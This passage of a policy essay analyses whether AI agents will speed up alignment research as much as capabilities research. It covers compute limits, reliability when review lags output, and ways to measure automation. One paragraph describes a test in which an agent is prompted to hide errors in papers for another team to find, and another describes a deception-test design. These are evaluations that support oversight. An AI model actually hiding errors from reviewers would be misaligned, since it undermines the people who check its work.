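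Alignment research can't exceed 2.5 times its old pace however fast the automated tasks become, so speeding them up further hardly helps. A forecast for alignment should therefore barely change if agents become even faster at coding, but it should change much more if they can reliably do another tenth of the work.

Compute needs can reverse which field speeds up more. The last two rows apply Greenblatt's rough formula to capabilities research, where 6.9 times the labour with the same chips gives a speed-up of 6.9^0.55, or about 2.9. On the extreme assumption that alignment research needed no extra compute, it would keep pace once AI could take over about 69% of it. If compute limited alignment research as much as capabilities research, its original speed-up of 2.3 would fall to about 1.6, and AI would again have to take over 90% of it for it to keep pace.

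Even reliable estimates of both speeds would not show whether alignment research was going fast enough, because the two fields have no common unit of progress. Griffin points out that what matters is whether researchers solve alignment for a given level of ability before a model reaches that level. If the next dangerous level would take capabilities researchers three years at their old pace, they would reach it in about five months at 6.9 times that pace. Alignment researchers working 2.3 times as fast would be ready in time only if their work would have taken no more than about a year at the old pace. Nobody knows how much alignment work remains, and that is much harder to estimate than either speed.

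### Faster output and reliable knowledge

The formula also treats a finished task as a successful one. Suppose an alignment team produces 100 results a year, of which 10 are wrong. Reviewers check all 100 and catch 8 of the mistakes. The team keeps 92 results, of which 2 (about 2%) are wrong.

Now suppose agents raise output to 1,000 results at the same error rate, but reviewers still have time to check only 100. On average, those 100 contain 10 mistakes, and the reviewers catch 8. The team keeps 992 results, and 92 of them, or about 9%, are wrong. It has roughly ten times as much research but can rely less on any single result. If it uses only the checked results, it has the same amount of reliable knowledge as before.

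AI reviewers could examine the other 900 results, which would help if they caught mistakes that the agents tend to miss. In capabilities research, later training runs would also reveal some of the wrong results. Alignment researchers may have to decide whether to rely on their results before any comparable test. Bowkis and colleagues warn that, at a given moment, no one may be able to tell whether most of the field's results are right or wrong.

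A forecast of alignment research should therefore separate how much work agents produce from how much of it people can trust. A tenfold increase in experiments might still be very useful for finding problems, since one confirmed case of dangerous behaviour can be enough to delay a release. It would be much less useful for showing that no serious problem exists.

### What a forecast should state

A useful forecast would first list the tasks in each field and the share of working time each takes now. For each task, it would estimate how much AI can take over by a given date and how much compute the work needs, and describe how people will check the result. It would also name a measurement that could prove the estimate wrong.

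| Kind of work | What the forecast should state | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code | The gain on large training runs as well as small programs | The compute needed each year to reach a fixed score |
| Laboratory software | The time saved in each field after review and correction | Records of researchers' time and of defects found later |
| Open problems with a score | The share of results that hold up on new data and larger models | Hidden tests and repeated experiments |
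| Choosing experiments and designing evaluations | How often AI's choices turn out better than experts' choices | Finished projects, with the later results hidden |
| Overall safety assessment | Who makes the judgment and how often serious errors get past them | Exercises with planted errors and linked evidence |

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 ways to track automation, including some of these measurements. They recommend that companies compare safety and capabilities research directly. The easiest ways are to report scores on tasks from each field and to survey staff by team. But current benchmarks mostly cover software engineering, so they leave out many safety tasks, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Staff may also stop reporting gains on a task once they no longer think of it as part of their job.

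Trials would give stronger evidence but cost more. Researchers would compare people working alone, AI working alone, and the two working together, on tasks from both fields. METR's pilot with a fine-tuning script could serve as a model. A matching trial in alignment research might ask participants to design a test for deception, with experts grading the designs without knowing which participants had the better AI. The grades would be less reliable than completion times, but the trial would measure work for which nobody has a good estimate of how much AI helps researchers.

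Chan and colleagues suggest estimating how much time each task takes with software that classifies what researchers have on their screens. This could show whether people in one field have moved from doing experiments to reviewing them, and whether review is taking up the time that agents saved. The software would miss thinking done away from the computer, which may be a large part of conceptual research, and staff may object to the surveillance.

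The most informative proposal for alignment may be to re-examine samples of AI-produced work and count the defects. Companies would record whether a person had reviewed each piece, how serious each defect was, and when someone found it. If reviewed work often turned out to be wrong months later, faster output would be weak evidence of progress. This method works best for code. It would be least reliable for research papers, where alignment researchers most need it, because experts may disagree about whether a paper is flawed and some flaws take years to discover.

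Bowkis and colleagues suggest tests that avoid some of this delay. One is to give agents the notes, code and meeting records from a project people have already completed, and compare how agents and people continue it. Another is to have agents predict groups of related events, which would show whether they can combine connected pieces of evidence correctly. In a third, one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team uses AI to help find them.

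Forecasters also need to know how companies divide their compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose this and that independent auditors check the figures. In a hypothetical example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 4% on other research, which includes safety. Under Greenblatt's formula, raising that 4% to 12% would make the other research about 1.6 times as fast without any improvement in AI. The gap between the two fields therefore depends partly on how companies choose to divide their compute.

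Together, these measurements could show whether, and where, the case for a growing gap is wrong. If AI helped alignment teams as much as capabilities teams on representative tasks, and their results held up equally well, forecasters would have little reason to assume shares as far apart as 90% and 60%. If both kinds of team sped up equally but more of the alignment results later failed, the difference would lie in how well results are checked. Better ways to tell which results are right would then do more to close the gap than more researchers or more agents.
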